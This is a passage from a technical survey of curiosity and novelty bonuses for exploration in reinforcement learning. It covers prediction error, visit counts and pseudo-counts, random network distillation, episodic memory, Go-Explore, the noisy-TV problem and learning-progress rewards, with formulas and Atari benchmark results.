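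In *Super Mario Bros.* the agent received no task reward, yet it learned to cross a little over 30% of the first level and to dodge or kill enemies. The researchers suggest that it learned to avoid dying because death confined it to a small part of the game, where its curiosity reward ran out. It could not get past a pit 38% of the way through the level, because clearing it takes a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

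They then tested whether what the agent learned on Level 1 helped it on other levels. The table gives the mean distance it covered, with curiosity as the only reward throughout.

| Training | Distance on Level 2 | Distance on Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 only | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 400 | 12 |
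| New level only, 3.5 million (Level 2) or 5 million (Level 3) | 456 | 42 |

The agent needed more training on Level 2, which looks quite different from Level 1. Within the margins of error, it then got no further than an agent trained longer on Level 2 alone. On Level 3 the old policy worked well immediately, but further training ruined it. Losing reward in familiar places is useful only if the agent can reach new ones, and this agent met an obstacle it could not pass. Its model already predicted everything before the obstacle, so the agent had almost no reward left to learn from and its policy slowly degenerated.

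### Choosing what to predict

Burda and colleagues, including three of ICM's inventors, compared the features ICM uses with three alternatives, judging each by whether it was stable, compact and sufficient. Stable features do not change during training, so the forward model has a fixed target. Compact features consist of few numbers and leave out irrelevant detail. Sufficient features retain everything important.

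| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes | Poor in every environment compared |
| Random features | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Beat random play in 70% of Atari games |
| Variational autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes | Good, but somewhat unstable and never better than the other two learned or random encodings |
| Inverse dynamics (as in ICM) | No | Yes | Maybe | Beat random play in 75% of Atari games |

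Random features come from an encoder whose weights stay at their random starting values. Random network distillation also uses an untrained network, but with random features the agent still has to predict the result of an action. Burda and colleagues were surprised at how well random features worked. They suggest that the forward model benefits from a target that never changes, and that Atari images are simple enough for a random encoding to preserve what matters.

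The percentages are for agents trained on curiosity alone, with the game score used only to evaluate them. In a direct comparison over 48 games, agents with inverse dynamics features beat those with random features in 55% of games, which is hardly a difference with only three runs per setting. The difference was clearer in tests of transfer. After training on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, agents with either kind of features did well on a second level that looked similar. On a level with night colours instead of day colours, only agents with inverse dynamics features benefited from their earlier training.

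Random features are the sensible first choice for an agent that will stay in one visually simple environment, because they need no training. Inverse dynamics features are more promising where the agent will meet new surroundings, but the evidence comes from only two pairs of levels in one game. Training an encoder in advance and then freezing it would make learned features stable, as random features are. But it is difficult to find images to train it on, because an agent that acts at random mostly sees the area around its starting point.

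Even with stable features, the reward for the same experience shrinks as the forward model learns, so the policy has to learn from a changing reward. Burda and colleagues countered this by dividing the reward by a running estimate of how much the returns vary. They also found that collecting experience from many copies of the environment at once, typically 128, made training much more stable.

### Errors from current world models

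Some recent agents learn a world model, a forward model accurate enough to train or plan with, and can take a curiosity reward from it without any additional network. Chakraborty (2025), in *DREAMer-VXS*, does this for a simulated vehicle that explores rooms with a laser scanner. Before each scan, the world model predicts a probability distribution $p$ over $z$, a compressed description of the vehicle's situation. After the scan it computes a corrected distribution $q$. The bonus is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which for a $z$ with separate possible values is

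$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \log_2 \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

When the observation determines $z$, the divergence equals the surprisal. For an unpressed button in the lamp room, $p$ assigns probability ¼ to each colour and $q$ assigns probability 1 to the observed colour, so the divergence is 2 bits.

Removing the bonus reduced the vehicle's mean return from 315.8 to 295.3 and its exploration score from 210 to 130. This is weak evidence for the bonus because it comes from one author's simulation, the task already rewarded every newly explored square metre, and the exploration score is supposedly a percentage but reaches 450 in one environment.

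In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) subtract the part of the prediction error that they expect training never to remove. After each world model update, they measure the remaining error on the same transition. A second network, the critic, learns to predict this remaining error from the observation and the action, and the reward is the error before the update minus the critic's prediction. They show that Schmidhuber's original reward and ICM are special cases in which the subtracted part is zero, as it would be in a fully deterministic world. In a small grid world with some random transitions, the method produced a more accurate world model, and did so faster, than plain prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation. The comparison did not test whether an agent would do better at a task.

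Some rewards that go by the name of prediction error involve no forward model. *Subjective functions* (2025) discusses several that use the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

where $V$ is the agent's estimate of its return. This measures how wrong the agent was about its future reward, not about its next observation. In one design from 2020, one value network learns from the task reward and another from the size of $\delta_t$. The second controls the agent during training and the first takes over for testing. For a sparse reward the choice between the two kinds of error is important. If the value estimates start at zero, they contain no error until the agent finds its first task reward, so $\delta_t$ cannot lead the agent there. A forward model makes errors from the first step.

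## Rewarding novelty: visit counts, random networks and episodic memory

Forward models make most of their errors in unfamiliar situations, so rewarding prediction error can lead an agent to new places. An agent can also measure novelty directly by counting how often it has been in each situation, then reward itself for reaching the rare ones. Counting requires no forward model, and in small worlds it comes with a mathematical guarantee.

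### Why the bonus is 1/√n

Suppose an agent has taken the same action in the same state $n$ times and averaged the rewards, each between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}} \approx \frac{1.36}{\sqrt{n}}$$

of the true mean with at least 95% probability. After 100 tries the margin is 0.14, and it takes 400 tries to halve it. If the agent adds the margin to its average, the sum is probably no lower than the true mean. The agent can then choose whichever action has the highest sum. If the action is as good as the sum suggested, the agent has lost nothing. If it is worse, the extra experience lowers the sum until another action looks better.

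Strehl and Littman (2008) applied this idea to tasks with many steps. In their method, which *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* takes as its starting point, the value of a state $x$ is

$$V(x) = \max_a \left[\hat R(x,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(x') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right]$$

where $\hat R$ is the average reward so far, the expectation runs over the next states $x'$ that the agent has seen follow, and $N(x,a)$ counts how often it took action $a$ in state $x$. The bonus is part of the value, so it also raises the value of states that lead to a rarely tried action. Strehl and Littman proved a limit on how much reward the agent loses before it behaves almost optimally.

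The square root matters for the proof because a $1/n$ bonus shrinks much faster than the agent's uncertainty. After 100 visits, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.1 but $1/n$ is only 0.01. An agent with a $1/n$ bonus can abandon a good action after a few unlucky results. Kolter and Ng (2009) proved that no bonus of at most $\beta/n$ can guarantee near-optimal learning. Bonuses proportional to information gain also fail, because the information gain from one more visit shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$.

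### What the agent counts

In the screen room, where ten pixels change at random, an agent could count visits to the room or appearances of each picture. After 1,000 steps, an agent that counts visits to the room gets a bonus of $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$. An agent that counts pictures has seen each of the 1,024 equally likely pictures about once on average, so its bonus still averages about 0.8 if the count includes the current appearance. That bonus would take roughly a million steps in the room to fall to 0.03, or a billion with twenty pixels.

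The designer's choice of what to count determines what the agent seeks, so counting rooms also has a drawback. Pressing a button in the lamp room doesn't take the agent to another room, so an agent that counts rooms has no reason to press one. If it counted combinations of button and colour, it would get a bonus of 1 for the first press of each button and 0.71 for the second.

When observations are images, visit counts are hard to use without choosing which images to treat as the same. A camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so nearly every exact count is zero and nearly every observation earns the same novelty bonus.

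### Counts from a density model

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration* solves this with a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible image based on the images seen so far. A new image can get a fairly high probability if it resembles old ones. The researchers convert these probabilities into a pseudo-count, which behaves like a visit count but generalizes across similar images.

Let $p$ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and $p'$ the probability after the model has trained on it once. If the model simply counted, an image with $\hat N$ appearances among $\hat n$ observations would have

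$$p = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad p' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

Substituting $\hat N = p\hat n$ into the equation for $p'$ gives $\hat n = (1-p')/(p'-p)$, and therefore

$$\hat N = \frac{p\,(1-p')}{p'-p}$$

An image that has appeared 5 times in 500 observations has $p = 0.01$ and $p' = 6/501$, and the formula returns exactly 5. A familiar-looking image that the agent has never seen also has a pseudo-count of about 5 if its probability rises from 0.0010 to 0.0012. A smaller relative increase in probability means that the image is more familiar.

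The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, which is 0.5 for a completely new image and 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with this bonus learned within 50 million frames to travel consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run reached 6,600 points.

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple density model with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The derivation assumes that training on an image never lowers its probability and that the model's learning rate falls as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training steps so far. A neural network satisfies neither assumption reliably. The researchers therefore used the prediction gain, $\log p' - \log p$, setting it to zero when it was negative and shrinking it in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

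PixelCNN beat the older model in 52 of 57 Atari games when each was used to compute a bonus for DQN. On *Private Eye* it raised the score from 8,359 to 15,807, but on *Montezuma's Revenge* the score fell from 3,706 to 2,514, so a better image model did not always help exploration.

Part of the success came from a change to the learning algorithm. DQN normally updates each value estimate from the one a step later, so a reward is slow to affect the estimates for much earlier steps. Ostrovski and colleagues also used the total reward that followed in the episode, which lets a reward affect those estimates directly. Faster learning matters because a novelty bonus fades. In the hardest sparse games, neither this change nor the bonus achieved much alone, but together they produced rapid progress.

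### Random network distillation

A density model needs an update and two evaluations for every observation, and pseudo-counts are difficult to run across many copies of an environment at once. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a cheaper signal, random network distillation (RND), which uses two networks:

1. The target network $f$ turns an observation into a list of numbers. Its weights are random and never change.
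2. The predictor network $\hat f$ sees the same observation and trains to produce the same numbers.
3. The intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the two outputs, $\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2$.

The numbers are arbitrary, but the predictor can match them only on images like those it trained on. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on pictures of handwritten zeros mixed with varying amounts of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the lower its error on new pictures of that digit. In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target on every image, which would end the reward everywhere, but ordinary training did not produce one.

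Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong. Only a lack of data indicates novelty.

| Source of error | How it arises | In RND |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little data | The predictor has trained on few similar examples | Present, and the intended signal |
| Randomness | Chance affects what the predictor has to predict | Absent, because the target always gives the same output for the same image |
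| Misspecified model | The predictor lacks information or capacity | Absent if the predictor can represent the target |
| Learning dynamics | Training fails to find the best predictor | Still possible |

In the screen room, a forward model's surprisal stays at 10 bits per step forever. RND's error can fall to zero, because the predictor only has to learn a fixed output for each of the 1,024 patterns. With a larger screen, learning all the outputs could still take a very long time.

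RND depends on two kinds of normalization. The agent scales the intrinsic reward by the variation in its returns, as in the large-scale curiosity study, so that one bonus weight can work across games and stages of training. It also subtracts each input pixel's running mean, divides by its running standard deviation, and clips the result to between −5 and 5. The target network's weights are fixed, so it cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs, and without this step its outputs may barely differ from one image to the next.

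The researchers trained most agents for 1.97 billion frames, with separate value estimates for the two rewards. The dynamics bonus in the table is a forward model's prediction error on random features. The agent that used this bonus was otherwise the same as the RND agent.

| Game | RND | PPO without a bonus | Dynamics bonus | Average human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
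| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND was the first method to beat the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The dynamics bonus did worse than no bonus, because the agent kept stepping back and forth between two rooms. RND's large gains on *Venture* and *Private Eye* are less convincing evidence for the bonus. When Ali Taïga and colleagues used Rainbow as the learner instead, RND still improved scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but ε-greedy exploration did at least as well as RND on the other two games.

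*Pitfall!* remained unsolved. The game has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions lose the player a few points, so agents tend to learn to stand still or pace near the start.

Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to pick up an object, but not plans that span a whole level. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for the locked doors at the end, which means leaving two easier doors shut even though opening them would earn points immediately. RND agents rarely saved the keys because the novelty of the last room is too distant to outweigh those points.

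### When the novelty signal fades

In *Self-supervised network distillation*, Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) found two weaknesses in RND's reward. The reward faded towards zero as the predictor improved, even for images from parts of the game that the predictor had not trained on. It also responded to a change of room but barely to small changes within one, because the random target gave similar images almost the same output.

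Their remedy, SND, trains the target network as well, using methods that push apart its outputs for different images. They tested three versions against a retrained RND in ten games, with nine runs per game. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best scores averaged 14,973 for the strongest version and 6,689 for RND. In *Jumper*, on a level chosen because ordinary PPO had never solved it, all three versions collected nearly the full reward of 10, while RND averaged 0.03.

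No version was best on every game. The version that did so well on *Montezuma's Revenge* scored less than half as much as RND on *Gravitar* and less than a third as much on *Private Eye*. All of them scored zero on *Pitfall!*. Pecháč and colleagues suspect that blinking and moving creatures in that game kept the images novel and the predictor's task difficult.

### Novelty within an episode

The bonuses so far are lifelong, meaning they compare an observation with everything the agent has ever seen. Once a corridor is familiar, the agent gets no bonus for walking down it again, even if it leads to rooms the agent has not finished exploring. An episodic bonus resets at the start of each episode, or attempt, so the agent earns the full bonus for its first walk down the corridor in every episode, but not for repeating the walk within that episode.

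In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov et al., 2018), the agent stores observations in memory during each episode. A network estimates whether the agent could get from a remembered observation to the current one in a few steps, and the agent earns a bonus when no remembered observation is that close.

*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) combines an episodic memory with RND. It compresses each observation with an encoder $\phi$ like ICM's.

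The agent then finds the $k$ stored encodings most similar to the current one and computes

$$r_{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} K_i} + c}, \qquad K_i = \frac{\epsilon}{d_i^2/d_m^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$, $d_m^2$ is a running average of squared distances to neighbours, and $\epsilon$ and $c$ are both 0.001. An identical neighbour has $K_i = 1$, so the sum works as an approximate visit count and the formula is the familiar $1/\sqrt n$. With ten identical neighbours the bonus is 0.32. With ten neighbours at the typical distance, $K_i$ is about 0.001 for each and the bonus is 9.9.

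Lifelong novelty enters as a multiplier:

$$r_i = r_{\text{episodic}} \times \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\},\, 5\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is 1 when RND's error is average and rises by 1 for each standard deviation above that. A scene that the agent has not seen in any episode can multiply the episodic bonus by up to five, while a familiar one leaves the bonus unchanged. Because this reward never disappears, the agent learns several policies that weight it differently, including one with zero weight for doing the task.

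Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall!*, the first positive score on the game without demonstrations or hand-crafted features. However, the game was almost deterministic in that test. The stricter standard uses sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random so that the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a sequence.

E3B, one of the bonuses in the invisible-path experiments, replaces the neighbours with a matrix. If $\phi(x)$ is the encoding of the current observation, the bonus is

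$$\phi(x)^\top C^{-1} \phi(x), \qquad C = \lambda I + \sum_j \phi(x_j)\,\phi(x_j)^\top$$

with the sum running over earlier observations in the episode and $\lambda$ a small constant. Suppose that there are only a few possible states and that each encoding has a 1 in that state's position and 0 elsewhere. Then $C$ is diagonal, its entries are visit counts plus $\lambda$, and the bonus is $1/(n+\lambda)$. For other encodings, the bonus is large when an observation points in a direction that earlier ones in the episode did not cover.

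*Agent57* (2020) extended Never Give Up with a mechanism that adjusts how often the agent uses each of its policies during training. The policies range from very exploratory to purely task-driven. It was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, again without sticky actions. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) kept the Never Give Up reward and reached the same milestone with about 200 times less experience. Both agents also changed the learner, so their scores do not measure how much the episodic bonus contributed.

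### Losing the way back

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argue that novelty bonuses have two structural problems, which they call detachment and derailment.

Detachment happens when an agent loses track of a promising place. Suppose the agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the west one, then wanders into the east one and explores all of it. The rest of the west maze is still novel, but the agent has already used up the bonus along the way there. By this time, the agent's network may also no longer encode the route.

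Derailment means failing to get back to a place the agent remembers. Most agents add random actions at every step, including on the way to the place where they should start exploring. If the route takes 200 exact actions and each has a 1% chance of being replaced by a wrong one, the agent arrives on 13% of attempts. If the chance is 5%, it arrives about once in 28,500 attempts.

Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of places and returning to them before it explores. It groups similar states into cells, for example by shrinking each game image to 11 × 8 pixels with a few shades of grey, and then repeats four steps:

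1. It picks a cell from the archive, usually favouring those it has visited less often.
2. It returns there without exploring, either by restoring a saved state of the simulator or by following a learned policy.
3. It explores from there, for example with 100 random actions.
4. It adds new cells to the archive and replaces the stored route to a known cell if it has found a better one.

Exploring from restored states produces only sequences of actions, so a further phase uses them as demonstrations to train a policy that works with sticky actions. The table lists the final scores from *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) beside the best earlier results with sticky actions.

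| Game | Go-Explore | Best earlier method | Average human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 7,588 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 19,671 | 3,282 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 2,281 | 1,916 | 1,187 |

The choice of cells matters as much here as the choice of what to count. When the researchers defined cells by the character's position, the room and, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the level and the keys held, scores rose to 1.7 million on that game and 102,571 on *Pitfall!*. The 400,000 points that Ali Taïga and colleagues cite for Go-Explore must also have relied on hand-coded cells like these, since the version without them scored about 44,000.

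Restoring saved states is a large advantage that the agents with bonuses did not have. With hand-coded cells, a version that instead used a learned policy to return to earlier states still scored 97,728 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 on *Pitfall!*. The principle therefore works without restoring states, though the scores are considerably lower.

A robotics experiment compares the approach with a count bonus more directly. A simulated arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and got a reward only for success. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a count-based agent the same cells as Go-Explore and 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore's exploration phase. The count-based agent never found a reward or learned to grasp reliably, while Go-Explore's final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. Because both methods used the same cells, a poor choice of what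 to count cannot explain the difference, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from derailment and how much from the benefit of restoring states.

Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022), in *First Go, then Post-Explore*, tested another part of the method, which is to keep exploring after reaching a goal. They compared agents that set their own goals with and without this step, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The agents that kept exploring reached a wider variety of states and performed better, both in grid worlds and in simulated control tasks.

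### Choosing a method in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 studies of memory networks and of Curiosity-Critic both used these signals, but only in small artificial worlds, so their results do not change the Atari rankings. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best average score in Pecháč and colleagues' 2023 comparison was about a third of Go-Explore's score three years earlier, though the amounts of training differed.

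Go-Explore has the strongest evidence when a simulator can save and restore its state. Otherwise, RND is a reasonable first bonus to try in a large environment that stays the same between episodes, because it needs little computation and works with any learner. An episodic bonus suits environments whose layout changes every episode, where a lifelong count may treat each new layout as novel. When the states are few enough to list, the agent can count its visits to each one.

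## The noisy-TV trap and rewards for learning

An agent rewarded for surprisal will go into the screen room and never leave. Each new picture there carries 10 bits, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the return from watching forever is

$$10 + 10\gamma + 10\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-\gamma} = 1{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

The four buttons in the lamp room yield at most 8 bits, or 7.9 after discounting. Pressing them first isn't worth the delay, because four steps away from the screen cost 39 bits. The task doesn't compete either. The prize at the end of the hallway is worth 0.90, so if surprisal is a bonus with a weight $\beta$ above about 0.0009, watching the screen is worth more than finishing the task. (These figures ignore the walk to the rooms.)

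Burda and colleagues point out in their large-scale study that even with a perfect forward model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent seeks out the most random transitions.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish state noise, which is present whatever the agent does, from action-triggered noise, which the agent's own actions switch on. State noise is harmless if it is the same everywhere and the agent can't prolong the episode. Grain in a camera image, for example, adds about the same reward at every step, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another. A wall of flickering pixels in one room adds reward only there, so it gives the agent a reason to prefer that room.

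Noise triggered by the agent's own actions is harder to escape because the agent can produce it anywhere. ICM's inverse dynamics features don't filter it out, because they are trained to capture whatever reveals the agent's action. If one action fills the camera with a random picture, representing that picture helps the encoder identify the action.

A third source of unpredictability is a deterministic process that the agent's model can't learn. Suppose a pseudorandom number generator with a 32-bit seed drives the screen. An ideal reasoner that knew the generator would only need to learn the seed to predict every picture. A neural network will almost certainly not find the rule, so its prediction error stays as high as it would if the pictures were truly random. The uncertainty is epistemic in principle, but this agent can't reduce it. Burda and colleagues note that a model's limits can produce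 the same trap as true randomness.

### The television and the room boundary

Burda and colleagues did not see the trap in the games of their large-scale study, so they added a television to the nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse dynamics features, though some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after training for long enough.

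The trap also appeared in *Montezuma's Revenge*, without a television. Under the forward-model bonus, the agent stepped endlessly between two rooms, which Burda and colleagues attribute to sticky actions, the game's random repeats of the agent's previous action. When the agent is near the edge of a room, the next image depends on whether the game repeats the action, which no model can predict with certainty. If the game repeated an action one time in four, the outcome would have 0.81 bits of entropy however often the agent had seen it. The squared error is probably large too, because the whole image changes with the room. The researchers saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*.

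The randomness that makes the test fair also created the noise that trapped the agent. Someone who adds randomness to a simulator for good reasons may create the same problem.

### Paying for improvement

Schmidhuber's second proposal of 1991 was to reward the model's improvement instead of its error. Bhaskara and Wang write a one-step version as

$$r_i = e(x_t, a_t \mid \theta_t) - e(x_t, a_t \mid \theta_{t+1})$$

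where $e$ is the prediction error on the latest transition, $\theta_t$ is the model before it trains on that transition and $\theta_{t+1}$ is the model afterwards. This is learning progress in its simplest form, and it costs one extra evaluation of the model per step.

In the lamp room, rewarding the drop in error gives the same total whether the model learns quickly or slowly. The error after one press of a button is the error before the next press, so the intermediate errors cancel and the rewards add up to the error the model started with. With the squared errors used earlier, that is 0.75 per button. Rewarding the error itself gave 1 for a fast learner and 3.95 for a slow one.

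In the screen room, training on a picture pulls the prediction towards it, so the error on that picture falls even though the model has learned nothing about the next one. Suppose each update closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between prediction and pixel. Once the predictions hover around ½, the average reward is $\alpha/2$ per pixel. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten pixels, the agent earns 0.5 per step, for a return of about 50. The same agent would get a return of 2.5 in the lamp room, so it still chooses the screen.

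The reward disappears if the agent measures improvement on pictures the model hasn't just trained on, because the average error on those no longer changes. Measuring this way takes more evaluations, and single measurements are so noisy that the agent has to average many of them. Burda and colleagues say they developed RND partly because improvement-based methods take a lot of computation and are hard to scale.

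### Information gain

An agent can also keep explicit beliefs about how the world works and reward itself when they change. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the information gain from a transition as the fall in entropy of the beliefs about the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{IG} = H[p(\theta \mid x_t, a_t)] - H[p(\theta \mid x_t, a_t, x_{t+1})]$$

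The reduction in the entropy of the agent's beliefs can be negative for a single observation, since a surprising result may leave the agent less certain. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones has the same average over outcomes but is never negative.

The world-model bonus in *DREAMer-VXS* is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it measures change in beliefs about the vehicle's current situation, while information gain measures change in beliefs about the rules. This difference is decisive in the screen room, where each picture gives the agent 10 bits of information about what is on the screen now and none about how the screen works.

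The table gives the return in each room at $\gamma = 0.99$. The rows use different units, so returns are comparable only within a row. The learning progress rows assume $\alpha = 0.1$, and the screen-room figures assume that the agent already knows the pixels are fair.

| Reward | Lamp room | Screen room | Empty room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprisal | 7.9 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Learning progress, measured on the picture just trained on | 2.5 | 50 | 0 |
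| Learning progress, measured on fresh pictures | 2.5 | 0 on average | 0 |
| Information gain | 7.9 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that doesn't know the pixels are fair can learn something from the screen. If it starts out treating every bias as equally likely, it gains 2.8 bits of information from the first picture and 1.97 from the second. Pressing a new button gives it 2 bits, so an agent rewarded for information gain would look at one picture, press all four buttons and then return to the screen. By about the hundredth picture, the gain has fallen to 0.07 bits, so the screen distracts the agent only temporarily.

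An agent can compute exact beliefs about ten pixels but not about a million neural network weights. In 2016, Houthooft and colleagues approximated such beliefs with VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration). Caron and colleagues describe VIME as a variational Bayesian network, which holds a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. After each transition, the agent measures how much those distributions changed and adds the result to the reward for an ordinary policy-learning algorithm.

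VIME was introduced without a proof that its bonus fades, but Caron and colleagues prove that information-gain bonuses converge to zero once the agent is certain enough about the environment. In practice, according to Hou and colleagues, these methods need a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images. Even with enough computation, the agent's approximate beliefs may be poor.

### Disagreement between models

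A cheaper stand-in for beliefs is a group of forward models that start from different random weights. Where data are scarce, the models make different predictions. Where data are plentiful, they converge, even if what they converge on is only the average of something random. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|f_k(x_t, a_t) - \bar f(x_t, a_t)\|^2$$

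Here $K$ is the number of models and $\bar f$ is their average prediction. In the screen room every model ends up predicting ½ for each pixel, so the disagreement disappears.

The advantage of disagreement over learning progress is that the agent can calculate the reward for an action before taking it, because the formula contains no $x_{t+1}$. The agent can therefore plan a route towards what it doesn't know. Sekar and colleagues did this in 2020 with Plan2Explore, which Caron and colleagues place among the methods that use information gain to plan over longer horizons.

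The agent has to train and query $K$ models instead of one, which is partly why Bhaskara and Wang left ensembles out of their comparison. The disagreement reward also doesn't account for noise in the outcome. If the models' disagreement and the noise are Gaussian with variances $V$ and $\sigma^2$, one observation yields $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + V/\sigma^2)$ bits. With $V = 1$, that is half a bit when $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 0.007 bits when $\sigma^2 = 100$, but the reward is the same in both cases. An agent may therefore spend a long time in a noisy place where it learns very slowly.

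### Subtracting the noise

In 2022 Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept a single forward model and gave it a second output, an estimate $\Sigma$ of how much the next observation varies by chance. According to Hou and colleagues, the reward is the squared error minus that estimate, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$r_i = \|x_{t+1} - f(x_t, a_t)\|^2 - \lambda\,\Sigma(x_t, a_t)$$

The second output adds little computation. With $\lambda = 1$ and a correct estimate, the expected squared error and the estimated variance for the ten pixels are both 2.5, so the reward averages zero.

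This works only if the estimate is accurate. If it is 10% too low, a reward of 0.25 per step remains, and an agent that watches forever gets a return of 25, compared with 3 from the lamp room for an agent that learns each colour from one press. The estimate is bound to be poor early in training, when exploration matters most.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues return to learning progress with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which uses a second network to smooth the measurements.

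1. After each step, the agent computes $\varepsilon_t$, the logarithm of the forward model's mean squared error, and stores it in a short queue with the observation and action.
2. After every $N$ steps, the forward model trains on the stored transitions. An error model $g$ trains on the queue. The errors in the queue date from before the update, so $g$ learns how wrong the previous forward model was in each situation.
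3. The reward is the previous model's expected error minus the current model's actual error, $r_i = g(x_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$.

In the screen room, the old and new models have the same average error, so the reward fluctuates around zero. In the lamp room, if each update halves the gap between prediction and truth, the squared error falls to a quarter of its previous value. Because of the logarithm, the reward is then $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ per update, however small the error already is. The reward ends only when the error stops falling, as it eventually does in a real network.

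Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and that under certain conditions one is zero exactly when the other is. They conclude that LPM is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but this is too strong because a lower bound doesn't rule out a large reward for a small gain. The proof also averages over the agent's prior beliefs about the parameters, while $g$ averages over recent transitions. Another theorem is meant to show that the error model is necessary, but its proof needs parameters that fit the data better than the chosen ones. No such parameters exist if the chosen ones are the best fit, as the paper recommends.

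The case for LPM therefore depends on its experiments. In the simplest, a picture of a handwritten 0 always led to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both transitions reached zero after about 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps, and for part of that time it rewarded the random transition more. EDT, an episodic bonus based on the estimated number of steps between observations, rewarded the random transition more throughout training.

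The researchers then measured how much of a three-room 3D maze the agents visited with no task reward. In one version, the middle room had a wall of flickering pixels. In another, taking the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM visited an average of 1,434 of the 2,176 possible positions with the flickering wall and 1,340 with the photographs, the most of any method in both versions. The researchers claim that LPM also did best without noise, but their reported averages imply about 1,269 positions for LPM and 1,276 for EDT.

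A third experiment used a simulated car in a valley and divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. These are some of the results, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations for the two leading methods:

| Method | Bins visited without noise (%) | Bins visited with noise (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
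| LPM | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Inverse dynamics features (as in ICM) | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise that the agent switches on almost eliminates exploration with inverse dynamics features. Noise harms LPM the least, but without noise LPM ranks only fifth of the seven methods tested. With noise, its lead over ensemble disagreement is well within the spread between runs. Ensembles look like the better choice here unless noise is likely or computation is limited.

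Hou and colleagues added two idle actions to Atari games, and in the noisy version these actions showed random photographs. LPM came first in four of six comparisons and lost only 3.9% of its score on *Space Invaders* with the noise added. These results show resistance to distraction more than skill at exploring, since *Space Invaders* is easy to explore. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a better test of exploration, LPM scored within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

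### Curiosity-Critic

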